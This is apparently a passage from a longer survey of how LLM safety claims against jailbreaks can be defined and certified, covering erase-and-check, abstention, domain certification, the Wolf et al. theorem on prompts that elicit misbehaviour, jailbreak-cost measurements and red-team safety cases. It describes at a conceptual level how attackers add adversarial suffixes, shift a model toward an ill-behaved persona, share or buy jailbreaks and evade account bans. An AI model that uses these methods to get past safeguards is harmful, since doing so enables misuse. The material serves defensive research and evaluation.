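*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) presents erase-and-check, a method that makes no assumption about how fragile an attack is. It uses a filter that classifies a prompt as harmful or safe. Suppose an attacker asks for bomb-making instructions and adds six meaningless tokens that make the filter miss the request. The method runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to d tokens. After six erasures, only the original request remains. If the filter classifies any version as harmful, the system blocks the prompt.

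The guarantee holds because, if an attacker adds at most d tokens to the end of a request, one of the erased versions is exactly the original request. A filter that recognises the original will therefore catch it. Covering every 20-token suffix takes only 21 checks, although there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible suffixes of that length.

The computation required rises quickly when attackers can add tokens elsewhere. The figures below are for a prompt that is 100 tokens long when it arrives.

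| Where the attacker may add tokens | Most tokens added | Versions to check |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 20 | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 20 | 1,811 |
| In any positions | 3 | 166,751 |
| In any positions | 20 | about 7 × 10²⁰ |

At a thousandth of a second per check, the checks in the third row would take almost three minutes. Kumar and colleagues measured how long it took to erase tokens from any positions, using a small filter and much shorter prompts. Erasing up to two tokens took 0.32 seconds per prompt, up to four took 4.6 seconds, and up to six took 28 seconds.

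Each additional check is also another chance to block a harmless prompt. If the filter wrongly flagged one text in a thousand, independently, 21 checks would block about 2% of harmless prompts and 167,000 checks would block nearly all of them. Real errors are not independent. Kumar and colleagues also reduced them by training the small filter on shortened versions of harmless prompts. With up to six tokens erased from any positions, the filter still passed 99.2% of harmless prompts.

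The method needs only one flagged version because its guarantee covers only harmful prompts. Kumar and colleagues do not certify that a harmless prompt will get through, since users rarely want their harmless requests blocked. The certificate therefore does not cover the author of a web page, who might want a chatbot to refuse to summarise it. A smoothing method that required a majority of the erased versions to look harmful could certify suffixes of at most d/2 tokens.

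Testers need only unaltered harmful requests to calculate the certified detection rate. Kumar and colleagues used AdvBench, a published collection of such requests. With the language model Llama 2 as the filter, the method detected 92% of 520 requests. The small filter detected all 120 in its test set. These rates are also lower bounds on the detection rates for the same requests when any suffix of up to d tokens is added.

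The theorem also depends on the sampling assumption, because it compares averages over a distribution H of harmful requests. Attackers whose requests are among the 8% that Llama 2 misses don't need a suffix. By the 3/p rule, a perfect score on 120 requests supports only the claim that the small filter misses fewer than 2.5% of requests drawn the same way. That claim doesn't cover attackers' requests, which are not drawn from AdvBench.

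*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang et al., 2026) avoids the exhaustive search by hiding tokens at random. As a simplified example, suppose an attacker changes 5 of a prompt's 100 tokens, and the defence repeatedly reads 10 tokens chosen at random. About 58% of these partial views contain no changed tokens, so the majority is right if the defence recognises the request from every clean view. If the attacker changes 10 tokens, only 33% of the views are clean, and a correct majority is no longer guaranteed.

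On Llama-3, the method reduced the success rate of attacks that use the model's internal calculations from 84.2% to 1.2%, while the model kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless requests. The 1.2% is a measured rate for those attacks, whereas the certificate covers every possible attack that changes up to a provable number of tokens.

### What editing certificates leave out

Erase-and-check certifies that a filter will detect a request it already recognises as harmful after an attacker adds a limited number of tokens. It does not cover paraphrases, because erasing tokens from "how do I make the thing that destroyed the bridge?" will not produce the original request. It also does not cover new kinds of harmful request that the filter has not learned to recognise, or role-play stories hundreds of tokens long. People can write all of these in ordinary language, without the specialised software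 that produces meaningless suffixes.

Safety guarantees also weaken as conversations get longer. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) starts from a guarantee that a conversation stays safe at each turn with probability at least p, whatever the attacker does within the permitted edits. The simplest guarantee for k turns is pᵏ. If p is 95%, this falls to 60% after 10 turns, 36% after 20 and 8% after 50. A developer who wants at least 90% can allow only two turns under this guarantee.

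Liu and colleagues improve the guarantee by grouping similar states of a conversation. Staying within a group may be safer than moving between groups, so a long conversation that rarely changes groups need not have the worst risk at every turn. In their example with 20 turns and three moves between groups, the guaranteed probability of safety rises from 12% to 24%. They also prove that for some systems without such structure, the probability of safety is no higher than pᵏ.

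In experiments on six older models, the measured safety always exceeded the calculated bound, even under a more realistic attack that gradually steers the conversation. But the formal certificate covers only small edits to reference messages, and the experiments allowed five character changes. Liu and colleagues state that the certificate does not extend to attacks that work through meaning. They also estimated some of the quantities in the bound by sampling, because the conditions needed to prove a useful value often do not hold in practice.

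### Guarantees for arbitrary inputs, with abstention

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) drops the distance limit. The attacker can submit any inputs and knows the training data, the classifier and the algorithm. In return, the system may abstain, and it receives a whole batch of inputs before deciding which to answer.

The system first learns a rule h from n labelled examples drawn from an ordinary distribution P. When the batch arrives, it looks for another rule that agrees with h on the training examples but disagrees with it on many inputs in the batch. It abstains on the batch inputs where the two rules disagree, then repeats the search until no such rule remains.

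This works because the true rule is one of the candidates and agrees with h on the training examples. If h were still wrong about many inputs in the batch, the search would find the true rule and continue. Most ordinary inputs are accepted, because rules that agree on all the training examples rarely disagree on new examples from P.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of the batch that the system answers wrongly is at most

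ε* = √[(2v/n) × log₂(2n)] + (1/n) × log₂(1/δ),

and the system abstains on at most the same share of ordinary inputs. Here v is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class of rules is: the largest number of inputs that rules in the class can label in every possible combination. The batch also contains n inputs.

This defence can stop an attacker who finds one mistake and sends it repeatedly, because it examines inputs in a batch, where the repetition is visible. A defence that judges each input separately cannot stop this attack once it has accepted the mistake. Goldwasser and colleagues tested a version of the method on handwritten letters by repeating the classifier's mistakes many times. The system remained accurate and abstained mostly on the attacker's inputs.

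Several assumptions make the guarantee hard to apply to a chatbot:

- The true rule must belong to a class with limited flexibility. If v is 10, ten million labelled examples reduce ε* to about 0.7%. If v is a million, which is plausible for a large neural network, an ε* of 1% would require about 800 billion examples.
- The right answer for a given input must not change after training. If safety depends on who is asking or on new events, no fixed rule based on the text alone is correct.
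- The system must see the batch before it answers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a service could review a day's inputs afterwards, but by then a chatbot would already have given out dangerous instructions.

The guarantee also limits only the rate of mistakes, so an ε* of 0.7% allows 70,000 mistakes in ten million requests. The 10,000 people who copied a jailbreak in the earlier example would make up 0.1% of the day's requests, so all of them could succeed without violating the guarantee. The limit on abstentions applies only to inputs from P, so people whose honest requests differ from the training examples may get no answer. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using the method where such refusals would unfairly affect one group.

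### An argument that failing prompts must exist

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that for many behaviours no amount of training will make a worst-case claim true, unless it removes the behaviour completely. They describe a language model as a mixture of two sources of text, one well behaved and one ill behaved. Their main theorem has three premises:

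- The ill-behaved source has some weight w above zero, however small.
- The ill-behaved source misbehaves after every prompt, at least on average.
- The two sources remain distinguishable. Each additional sentence drawn from the ill-behaved source raises the logarithm of the odds in its favour by more than b on average.

The proof uses the ordinary rule for updating probabilities. After a prompt s, the odds that the model continues like the ill-behaved source are

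[w / (1 − w)] × [probability of s under the ill-behaved source / probability of s under the well-behaved source].

A prompt that the ill-behaved source is much more likely to write therefore shifts the model towards that source. Wolf and colleagues score behaviour from −1 to 1 and prove that some prompt brings the model's average score to within ε of the ill-behaved source's limit. The number of sentences it needs is

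[log(1/w) + log(1/ε) + log 4] / b.

Their experiments with Llama models suggest values of 18 to 30 for log(1/w) and 5 to 20 for b. If log(1/w) is 18 and b is 5, the ill-behaved source has a weight of about one in 66 million, and five sentences are enough for an ε of 0.1. If further training made the weight a thousand times smaller, the attacker would need only one more sentence.

Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 13B, a model trained to be helpful and harmless. They could not extract its ill-behaved part, so they trained a copy to misbehave and used the copy's sentences to prompt the original. The theory predicted that the original would start misbehaving after about three sentences, close to what happened. Instructions placed before the user's prompt delay this change but do not prevent it. In a conversation, the attacker has to write more, because the model's own good replies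 make it more likely to keep behaving well.

The mixture is the least controversial premise, since any distribution over texts can be described as one. The other premises are stronger. It is easy to imagine a source that is disagreeable after every prompt, and the experiments studied traits such as agreeableness and opposition to immigration. It is harder to imagine a source that gives accurate instructions for a weapon after every prompt, and a model that never learned those instructions cannot supply them. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that real models may not divide neatly into such sources, and that if the sources become harder to distinguish as the prompt grows, the required prompt length will follow a different formula.

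They also note that limiting prompt length could protect a model in theory. But a limit of a few sentences would make a public chatbot nearly useless. *Mission Impossible* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion from a different premise, that an attacker can shift the probabilities of a model's replies by a limited amount. The stronger the attacker and the larger the share of possible replies that are harmful, the more likely the attacker is to find a jailbreak.

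The strongest counterargument is that developers can add other components to the model. Wolf and colleagues consider a system that generates n responses and returns the best behaved. This lengthens the prompt needed to elicit bad behaviour by only log(n)/b sentences, or about 1.4 sentences for 1,000 responses when b is 5. However, this system must always return a response, and their theorem does not cover systems that can withhold all of them.

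### Certificates for every prompt

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, build a system that can refuse in this way and prove a limit that holds for every possible prompt. The system is meant for specialised services, such as a chatbot that answers only health questions. A general language model generates a reply to the prompt. A second, smaller model, the guide, is trained only on text about the permitted topic and is not given the prompt. The system returns the reply only if the general model's probability for it is at most 2^(kN) times the guide's, where N is the number of tokens in the reply and k sets the strictness. Otherwise it tries again, up to T times, and then abstains.

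For every prompt x and every reply y, the probability of returning y is then at most

T × 2^(kN) × G(y),

where G(y) is the probability that the guide gives to y. The prompt does not appear in this expression, so no jailbreak can raise the limit.

Suppose the guide gives each token of a 20-token reply about tax fraud a probability of 1%, so G(y) is 10⁻⁴⁰. If 2ᵏ is 10 and T is 5, no prompt can produce that exact reply with a probability above 5 × 10⁻²⁰. But with ten suitable choices for each token, the same advice can be worded in 10²⁰ ways. The limits for all these versions add up to 5, which is useless as a limit because a probability can't exceed 1.

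Emde and colleagues recognise that they cannot list every forbidden reply or add up the limits for all of them, so they calculate the limit for each reply in a finite collection and report the largest. The guarantee covers every input, but the evidence depends on a sample of outputs. The method also needs a narrow topic, because a guide that had learned from everything a general chatbot may discuss would give fairly high probabilities to many dangerous replies too.

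Other recent certificates also rest on unproven assumptions. *C-SafeGen* (2026) calculates a high-confidence upper limit on the safety risk of a given way of generating text, but a separate guardrail model classifies outputs as safe or unsafe, so any mistakes in its classifications affect the limit. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes formal limits on the probability of harmful outputs, because existing verification methods do not readily apply to language models and estimates from sampled prompts are not rigorous certificates.

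*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reviews 38 studies of ways to specify, verify and enforce safe plans for models that carry out tasks. Automatic translations of ordinary language into formal rules are usually well formed but often have the wrong meaning, so a proof based on them may establish the wrong property. Monitoring agents while they work is the only approach that has been shown to work in production, and its guarantees cover only the next one or few steps.

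### Sets that developers can both state and check

A useful set S needs an exact description and a practical way to check that the system behaves correctly on every input in it. The sets that matter most for public chatbots usually lack one or the other.

| Set S | Exact description? | Affordable check? |
|---|---|---|
| Every combination of choices from a few menus | Yes | Yes, by trying them all |
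| Every image within a short distance of a given image | Yes | Yes, by smoothing, if the classifier is stable enough |
| A listed request with up to 20 tokens added at the end | Yes | Yes, with 21 filter checks |
| A listed request with up to 20 tokens added anywhere | Yes | No |
| Every prompt of up to 1,000 tokens | Yes | Only for particular replies from a specialised system |
| Every paraphrase of a listed request | No | No |
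| Every harmful request | No | No |

Menus work well for narrow services. A billing assistant with four menus of 20 choices has 160,000 possible inputs. If it always gives the same reply to the same choices, testers can check every input once and make a worst-case claim without statistics. If its replies are random, they have to put an upper bound on the failure probability of each input separately.

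Developers can make a claim about free text by certifying a list of requests. The small filter in Kumar and colleagues' experiment flagged all 120 test requests and always gives the same answer to the same text, so its certificate covers each of those requests followed by any suffix of up to d tokens. This requires no assumption about how often attackers send them. Developers need the sampling assumption only when they extend the claim to requests not on the list. They could therefore list the few hundred requests that worry them most and certify each one, as long as they present the result as a claim about that list.

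The provider can enforce the limits of some sets but not others. A menu restricts users to its options, and a service can reject prompts above a maximum length. But no service can require that an attacker's message be a listed request plus at most 20 tokens, because recognising such messages is the problem the filter is meant to solve. If an attacker adds a twenty-first token or rewords the request, the message is outside S, and the chatbot may still answer it.

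## Define the domain by the attacker's resources and effort

Attackers can use inputs outside any set that developers certify, so some security researchers describe the attacker instead of the inputs. These researchers state who the attackers are, what resources they have and how much effort it takes to make the system fail. The attackers may choose any input, because the researchers are measuring the effort needed to find one that causes a failure.

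Cryptographers have long compared the resources needed to break a cipher with the value of the data to the person breaking it. In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) asked whether engineers could measure the security of a whole computer system in similar terms, as precisely as they already measured reliability. The official ratings of the time, such as the levels in the US government's "Orange Book", mostly reflected the safeguards designers had included, so a system with a higher rating was not necessarily harder to break into.

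### From time to effort

Littlewood and colleagues replaced each concept in reliability theory with a counterpart in security.

| Reliability | Security |
|---|---|
| Failure | Breach (behaviour that violates the security requirements) |
| Fault | Vulnerability |
| Usage environment | The population of attackers, together with ordinary use |
| Time to the next failure | Effort to the next breach |

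They found it hardest to replace time with effort. A system that nobody attacks can run for years without a breach, so those years are no evidence that it would resist an attack. Effort includes the attackers' money, hours, skill and experience, as well as work the system's owner never sees, such as practising on another system. It also includes bribes, which take almost no time but are more likely to succeed when they are larger.

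Let E be the effort that the next breach will take. The security function is

R(e) = P(E > e),

the probability that the system survives an attack on which people spend effort e. In the simplest model, the chance of a breach in the next hour of work is always the same, and R(e) is e^(−λe). If λ is one breach per 100 hours of work, the system has a 67% chance of surviving 40 hours and an 8% chance of surviving 250.

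An owner usually wants to know the chance of a breach within the next year, which also depends on how much effort attackers will make in that time. Littlewood and colleagues don't estimate that effort, because it is hard to find out and they consider it more natural to treat security as the system's ability to resist a specified amount of effort. Their claim is conditional on that amount, much as a failure rate for people who are not searching for failures is conditional on that kind of use, so developers can state it without knowing what share of requests will be hostile.

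### Attackers who learn and invent

Littlewood and colleagues raised several objections to their own proposal. Reliability engineers can list every possible input, at least in principle, but it is unclear whether anyone can list every possible attack, because attackers sometimes "invent that which has not been thought of". Attackers also give up on methods that keep failing, so the probability of each kind of input changes as they work. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that security never has the fixed operational profile that reliability engineers rely on.

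Littlewood and colleagues considered the reply that nature also produces inputs that engineers could have anticipated but didn't, and that to the owner, these inputs and attacks both look like surprises. This is a good reason to use probabilities in security too, but an attack that worked is likely to recur, unlike a rare natural event. Littlewood and colleagues note that some vulnerabilities, once found, allow many further breaches with little effort. Their E therefore covers only the first breach through each vulnerability.

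Learning also affects the shape of R(e). Each further hour of effort is less likely to produce a breach if attackers try their most promising ideas first, but more likely if they learn from failed attempts. The constant rate λ is a reasonable approximation only if these effects roughly cancel out, and whether they do is a question Littlewood and colleagues left to experiments. R(e) also may not fall to zero as effort grows, since some systems might withstand any amount of it.

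It is also unclear how to add up the efforts of several people. If breaches occur at a constant rate and attackers work independently, only the total effort matters. A thousand people who each try for 15 minutes then have the same 92% chance of a breach as one person who works for 250 hours. Littlewood and colleagues doubted this result. For a chatbot, the thousand people's true chance could be lower or higher. If they all paste in the same old jailbreak, the last 999 add almost nothing. If they tell one another what nearly worked, they may do better than one person working alone.

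### What experiments on effort found

Two of the researchers behind this theory then helped to test it. In *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (1993), Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues let computer engineering students at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden attack a network of 22 workstations that other people were using normally. Thirteen students took part over seven weeks and reported 25 breaches. About two thirds of their methods were standard ones they seem to have already known. Nine students tried to restart a workstation in a mode that would give them full control of it, and all succeeded. Seven of them went on to take over the whole system. Some were disappointed that it had been so easy and stopped taking part.

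Olovsson and colleagues wanted to express effort as a single number but could not. One password-guessing program ran for about 24 hours on all 22 workstations and found seven passwords. The effort could be counted as the short time a student took to set it up, one day of waiting, or 528 hours of computing. The program was free to download, so the student's time did not include the work of the people who wrote it. One student had to look up how to restart the workstation and took much longer than those who already knew. Many students did not report the time they spent thinking and planning.

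*A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (Jonsson and Olovsson, 1997) uses data from intrusion experiments to divide an attack into three phases. Attackers first learn about the system, then try standard methods, and finally invent new ones. Breaches are most likely in the standard phase, where the times between them followed an exponential distribution. The constant rate λ therefore seems to work in that phase, and the usual reliability methods might work too.

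Jonsson and Olovsson expected attacks in the innovative phase to have a low chance of success. Engineers could perhaps neglect that phase for a network with a dozen attackers. But a public chatbot may have thousands of people trying new attacks, and each success can become a standard method for everybody else.

Evaluators can also calculate effort from a map of the system's weaknesses. Ortalo, Deswarte and Kaâniche did this for a large Unix system over more than a year in *Experimenting Quantitative Evaluation Tools for Monitoring Operational Security*. They drew a graph in which each point is a set of access rights and each arrow is a way to get from one set to another, such as guessing a weak password. They assigned each arrow a success rate λ, so that it takes an average effort of 1/λ. They then calculated the mean effort an attacker needs to reach a target such as the administrator's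 account.

The mean effort needed to reach a target depends on how attackers behave. Suppose the only route has two steps that take an hour each on average, so the mean effort is two hours. Then somebody accidentally opens a second route, with steps that average one hour and ten hours. If attackers follow whichever first step succeeds and never turn back, the formulas of Ortalo and colleagues give a mean effort of six hours. If attackers can return to the other route, the mean is about 1.8 hours. An engineer who assumed that attackers never turn back would conclude that the extra weakness had made the system three times as secure.

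Ortalo and colleagues did not expect to validate their figures directly, because real attacks on any one system are too rare and teams hired to attack it may not behave like real intruders. Public vulnerability records are also little help. Ozment (2007), in *Improving Vulnerability Discovery Models*, knew of no database that accurately recorded the effort spent finding each vulnerability. Some researchers used a program's number of users as a substitute, but Ozment saw no evidence that the number of people searching for flaws rises in proportion to the number of users. At best, such data can describe how quickly people found flaws under the conditions of the time, and the estimate becomes unreliable if more people start searching or better tools appear.

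### Putting a price on a jailbreak

Researchers who test chatbots can record effort more easily, because they can count queries and add up their cost, but they usually report only the share of attacks that succeed. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) proposes lower scores for attacks that take more steps, but in its experiments even the slowest successful attack scores at least 80% as much as an immediate one. Developers could use such a score to rank attacks, but not to find out whether a particular person could afford one.

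In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) at FAR.AI estimate the dollar cost of finding a universal jailbreak. They assembled 67 jailbreaking techniques, which give more than 100 million possible combinations, and in July 2026 tried 1,000 random combinations on each of four models. They counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked more than 75% of the time in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. They found 63 for Grok 4.5, at an average cost of about $58 each, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each.

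Timm and colleagues found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so they could give only a lower bound on the effort required. By the 3/p rule, 1,000 failed tries imply with 95% confidence that a random searcher would need more than 330 tries on average. This bound applies only to random search, and they left out methods that adapt to the target.

The choice of combinations made a large difference on the weaker models. When specialists selected 500 combinations, the share that were universal jailbreaks rose from 6% to 77% (385) for Grok 4.5 and from 2% to 46% (231) for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The price of finding a jailbreak is therefore hard to interpret unless testers also report who is searching for it.

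### A safety case built on effort

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) uses attackers' effort to estimate how much harm an AI assistant would cause. It considers a hypothetical developer whose model, without safeguards, could help someone cause large-scale harm.

The developer starts with a threat model, a description of the attackers to consider. Here the attacker is a "novice", one person with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000 to spend. The developer counts only serious attempts, meaning those that take the novice more than two weeks.

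Specialists then write a set of harmful requests that covers each stage of the plan, in the proportions a malicious user would need. They withhold the requests from the team that builds the safeguards, so nobody can tune the safeguards to the test.

Next, the developer pays a red team to try to break the safeguards and get these requests answered. The team includes contractors with a record of evading safeguards and members of the public who earn money only when they succeed. They can start with the easiest requests, word them however they like, split them up, consult other AI models or buy jailbreaks on black markets. Each answer gets a score from 0 to 1 for how helpful it is compared with the unprotected model's answer. For each tester, the developer plots requests fulfilled against hours spent. A curve may stay almost flat for weeks and then rise sharply when the tester finds a universal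 jailbreak.

Account bans would interrupt this work, so instead of banning testers, the developer tells them when they would have lost their account and adds time to their total. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. If a tester would have lost four accounts and a new one takes six hours, the developer adds 24 hours. Experts adjust this estimate for illegal shortcuts that the team cannot try. The developer then combines the curves and extrapolates them.

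### From hours to harm

To find out whether the extra hours would deter people, the developer uses what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model. Let a be the number of attempts per year, H the average harm if one succeeds, p(t) the chance of success after t days of work, and f(t) the probability density of the time that novices are willing to spend. The expected harm per year is

a × H × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

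Safeguards affect p(t). If a novice makes Q requests a day, the first r requests take r/Q days with an unprotected model. With safeguards, the novice spends a further E(r) days evading them and only then has the same chance of success:

p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q).

To calculate the uplift, the harm that the assistant adds, the developer subtracts the expected harm with no assistant from the expected harm with the safeguarded assistant.

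Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 people a year begin an attempt. Each needs 150 answers and asks for five a day, which takes 30 days with an unprotected model. The safeguards add 60 days. The same research would take 120 days without any assistant. Only people who get all the answers can succeed, and their chance is 10%. The time people are willing to spend follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 days.

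| Situation | Days needed | Share who persist | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant without safeguards | 30 | 37% | 3.7 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 90 | 5% | 0.5 |
| No assistant | 120 | 2% | 0.2 |

The unprotected assistant adds about 3.5 successful attempts a year, and the protected one adds about 0.3. If a better jailbreak cuts the time needed to evade the safeguards from 60 days to 10, the protected assistant adds about 2.5. A developer who has set a limit of one additional success a year would then have to repair the safeguards or restrict access.

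### The claims and the one-month window

The safety case that Clymer and colleagues build from these steps concludes that the assistant does not raise a certain class of risk above a threshold. It depends on four main claims:

- The assistant could raise the risk above the threshold only by helping novices along the route that the developer has studied.
- The tests do not underestimate the risk at any time in the following month.
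- If the forecast risk approaches the threshold, the developer corrects the problem within a month.
- The safeguards stay in place and keep working.

The second claim needs the most support. The requests must be representative, the testers must on average be more competent than novices, and the model must behave the same way in tests as in use. Clymer and colleagues list expert judgement as the evidence for the choice of requests and for the uplift model. They call their own uplift model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and advise caution if the conclusion depends on its details.

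The one-month window works only if attempts take a long time. A jailbreak that defeats every safeguard causes no large-scale harm on its first day if a novice still needs months of work. In an example simulation, the risk crossed the threshold three months after such a jailbreak appeared, so a developer who responded within one month would be in time. Clymer and colleagues describe the month as arbitrary. It would be far too long if a few answers were enough to cause the harm within days, and they do not resolve such cases.

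The simulation also assumes that a published jailbreak does not change how many people make an attempt. This is optimistic, because the news can attract new attackers. The developer can allow for this by assuming many attempts from the start, but has little evidence for choosing the number.

### Willingness to spend

Developers who measure the effort needed to find a failure do not need to know how often attackers will use each prompt. Testers choose prompts strategically, as attackers do, so the hours they take to find a failure already account for the attackers' search. But developers still need to know how attackers are distributed by the resources and effort they are willing to commit.

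If the time that attackers are willing to spend on a jailbreak follows an exponential distribution with a mean of two hours, the share willing to spend at least t hours is e^(−t/2). About 88% would spend the time needed for a breach that takes 15 minutes, but only 5% would spend six hours. Strengthening the safeguards to raise the required time from 15 minutes to six hours would therefore stop most attackers.

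This lasts only until somebody publishes a jailbreak. Among 1,000 attackers, about 50 would be willing to spend six hours. If each has a 5% chance of posting the result, the chance that at least one does is 92%. The others then need perhaps a minute to copy it, and more than 99% of them would be willing to spend that long.

Estimates for breaches that take many hours depend heavily on the few most determined people. In a different population, 95% of attackers might have an average limit of one hour and 5% an average limit of 21 hours, and the overall mean would still be two hours.

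| Effort needed | Share who can afford it, one exponential group | Share who can afford it, mixed population |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 88% | 79% |
| 6 hours | 5% | 4% |
| 40 hours | 2 in a billion | 0.7% |

At six hours of effort, a developer could hardly tell the two populations apart. At 40 hours, they would expect no successful attackers among 1,000 people in the first population and about seven in the second. Experts may be able to guess how long a typical attacker will persist, but whether a strong safeguard fails depends on the most persistent 1%.

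The required effort also varies among attackers, because some are luckier or more skilled. Suppose the time attackers are willing to spend and the time they need are independent and exponentially distributed, with means of two and six hours. The share who succeed is then 2/(2 + 6), or 25%, compared with 5% when everyone needs exactly six hours. Developers who report only the average time to a jailbreak can therefore make the safeguards look much stronger than they are.

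Finally, how much effort attackers will make depends on the reward, as Littlewood and colleagues pointed out. If a new model gives better help with a dangerous plan, more people may be willing to spend six hours on a jailbreak, and the same safeguards will stop fewer of them.

### A drafted definition

A developer could combine these elements into a definition such as this one, with invented figures:

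> The claim covers people who work alone, have no training in biology or in evading AI safeguards, can spend up to $30,000 and reach the model only through the public service. With version 7 of the safeguards, fewer than 5% of them could get useful answers to half of a fixed list of 100 harmful requests within 200 hours, including time spent replacing banned accounts. The claim expires 30 days after the latest red-team test, or as soon as a working universal jailbreak becomes public.

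Some parts are much easier to check than others.

| Part of the definition | Can the developer check it? |
|---|---|
| Version of the safeguards and date of the latest test | Yes, from its own records |
| Access only through the public service | Yes, as long as it would notice if somebody stole the model |
| Fewer than 5% succeed within 200 hours | Only by experiments with recruited testers |
| The 100 requests are the ones an attacker would need | Only by asking experts |
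| The person works alone, has no training and spends at most $30,000 | For testers but not for users |
| No working universal jailbreak is public | Partly, because private groups also share them |

By the 3/p rule, the experiment would support the 5% figure at 95% confidence only if 60 testers who resemble the people in the definition each tried for 200 hours and all failed. That is 12,000 hours, or about six years of full-time work for one person. Using more skilled testers would make the estimate more conservative, and the developer could stop early if several testers succeeded. The rule also requires the testers to work independently, while real attackers can exchange ideas.

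The developer can't block users who fall outside the definition. A chatbot provider, for example, can't tell which users have $40,000 or a helpful friend, so those users can send the same requests as everyone else.

### Skilled attackers

Novices are convenient attackers to study because developers can hire people who are at least as capable. Professional criminals, government agencies and trained biologists are much harder to imitate. Clymer and colleagues leave them out by claiming that novices are the only people the assistant could help enough to matter. This is plausible if experts already know most of what the assistant could tell them, but an expert in one field may need help in another. A biologist might know how to grow a pathogen but not how to buy the equipment without attracting attention. Leaving these people out of the claim also doesn't remove any legal duty the provider has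 to consider them.

The best novices may be far more capable than the average novice. The safety case requires testers who are more competent than novices on average, which does not guarantee that they match the best of 1,000 attackers. For example, some attackers with no knowledge of biology may have spent years breaking chatbots as a hobby. Clymer and colleagues would still classify them as novices because they lack experience in the field where they would do harm.

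Developers could write a separate claim for each type of attacker, such as one for a novice with $30,000 and another for a team of five specialists with $1 million. They might be able to support only the first, but readers of the safety case would then at least know which attackers the safeguards are unlikely to stop.

### Sharing and shopping around

Clymer and colleagues expect attackers to share jailbreaks, so their imagined developer pays people who report them, and buys them on black markets if the price falls to what a novice might pay. It retrains its models and classifiers every 24 hours on the jailbreaks it learns about. The red team keeps working after release and searches the internet for new methods, so a published jailbreak lowers the measured effort almost as soon as novices can use it.

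These precautions work only for jailbreaks that the developer can find. Attackers may share a method within a closed group, and they can also use each other's failures. In an example from Littlewood and colleagues, an attacker who has tried many passwords without success can sell the list to somebody else, who then has fewer left to try. The uplift model leaves out this kind of cooperation because it treats attempts as independent. Ozment describes a similar problem in ordinary software, where discovering a new type of vulnerability can lead people to find many more of the same type in a short time.

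Attackers stopped by one model's safeguards can also try another company's weaker model. Timm and colleagues found that the cost of a universal jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold between models. A strong safeguard on one model then affects which model people misuse more than it affects how much help they get. This also complicates the uplift calculation, because if a rival's model gives the same dangerous help for $58, attackers would have that help even if the developer released nothing. The developer can then truthfully report that its own model adds little harm, and this is easier to show when the rival's safeguards are weaker.

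### Automated attackers

Testers who measure effort in hours usually mean a person's working time. A program can run for those hours at night, on many accounts at once, for the price of the computing. The random search by Timm and colleagues did not need an expert to guide it. If attackers can buy a tool that does the work of a skilled tester, a claim about 200 hours of effort no longer describes an obstacle for them.

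A limit in dollars avoids this problem only temporarily, because prices fall. Suppose a jailbreak costs $120,000 to find, four times the novice's budget. If better tools halve the cost every six months, the novice can afford it after a year, even though neither the model nor its safeguards have changed. Clymer and colleagues partly allow for this by letting testers use other AI models and by repeating the tests. Each result then reflects the tools available at the time, which is a good reason to give the claim an expiry date.

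Providers can also require resources that automation does not make much cheaper, such as verified identities. Suppose the provider bans an account after 20 suspicious requests and a new verified account costs $100. A program that needs 1,000 suspicious requests to find a jailbreak would use up 50 accounts, which cost $5,000. The attacker can reduce this cost by practising on a model that nobody monitors, because inputs that fool one model often fool others, as Goodfellow observed. An attacker who then sends the provider only the 40 most promising requests needs two accounts, which cost $200.

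## Limit the use and the consequences instead of describing inputs

A claim that attacks take a lot of effort weakens as tools make them easier. But if a system can do little damage even when an attacker controls it completely, how hard it is to take control hardly matters. Some safety engineers and security researchers would therefore define the domain by what people use the system for and what its outputs can do. They doubt that any description of inputs can support a safety claim for a general-purpose model, whether it states how often each input occurs or specifies a set of inputs on which the model must never fail.

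### Assessing one use at a time

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) compares the same humanoid robot in two workplaces. In a care home it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so engineers limit the force it can apply. In a factory the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important precaution may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they approach. The paper calls this assessment of a system in a particular setting "downstream" safety, while "upstream" safety concerns what a model can do in any product, such as help someone make a bomb.

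Even simple parts are hard to assess without knowing their use. One of the three researchers advised on a flat electric motor for cars that could be arranged in several ways to drive a single wheel or a whole axle. Analysing every arrangement was more complex than analysing an actual design. McDermid and colleagues also note that in some tests jailbreaks succeed tens of percent of the time, while safety engineers often aim for one failure in a million operations or fewer. They argue that the context of use determines whether the higher rate is acceptable. If a model only sorts a company's invoices into folders, a successful jailbreak may do no more than misfile an invoice.

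Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, applies the same reasoning to the operational design domain. General-purpose models have no defined operating conditions, and Khlaaf argues that this leaves too many applications for their risks to be tractable to evaluate. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design, never a "generic" vehicle. Likewise, a provider that wants to offer a model for many purposes should assess the risks of each one separately.

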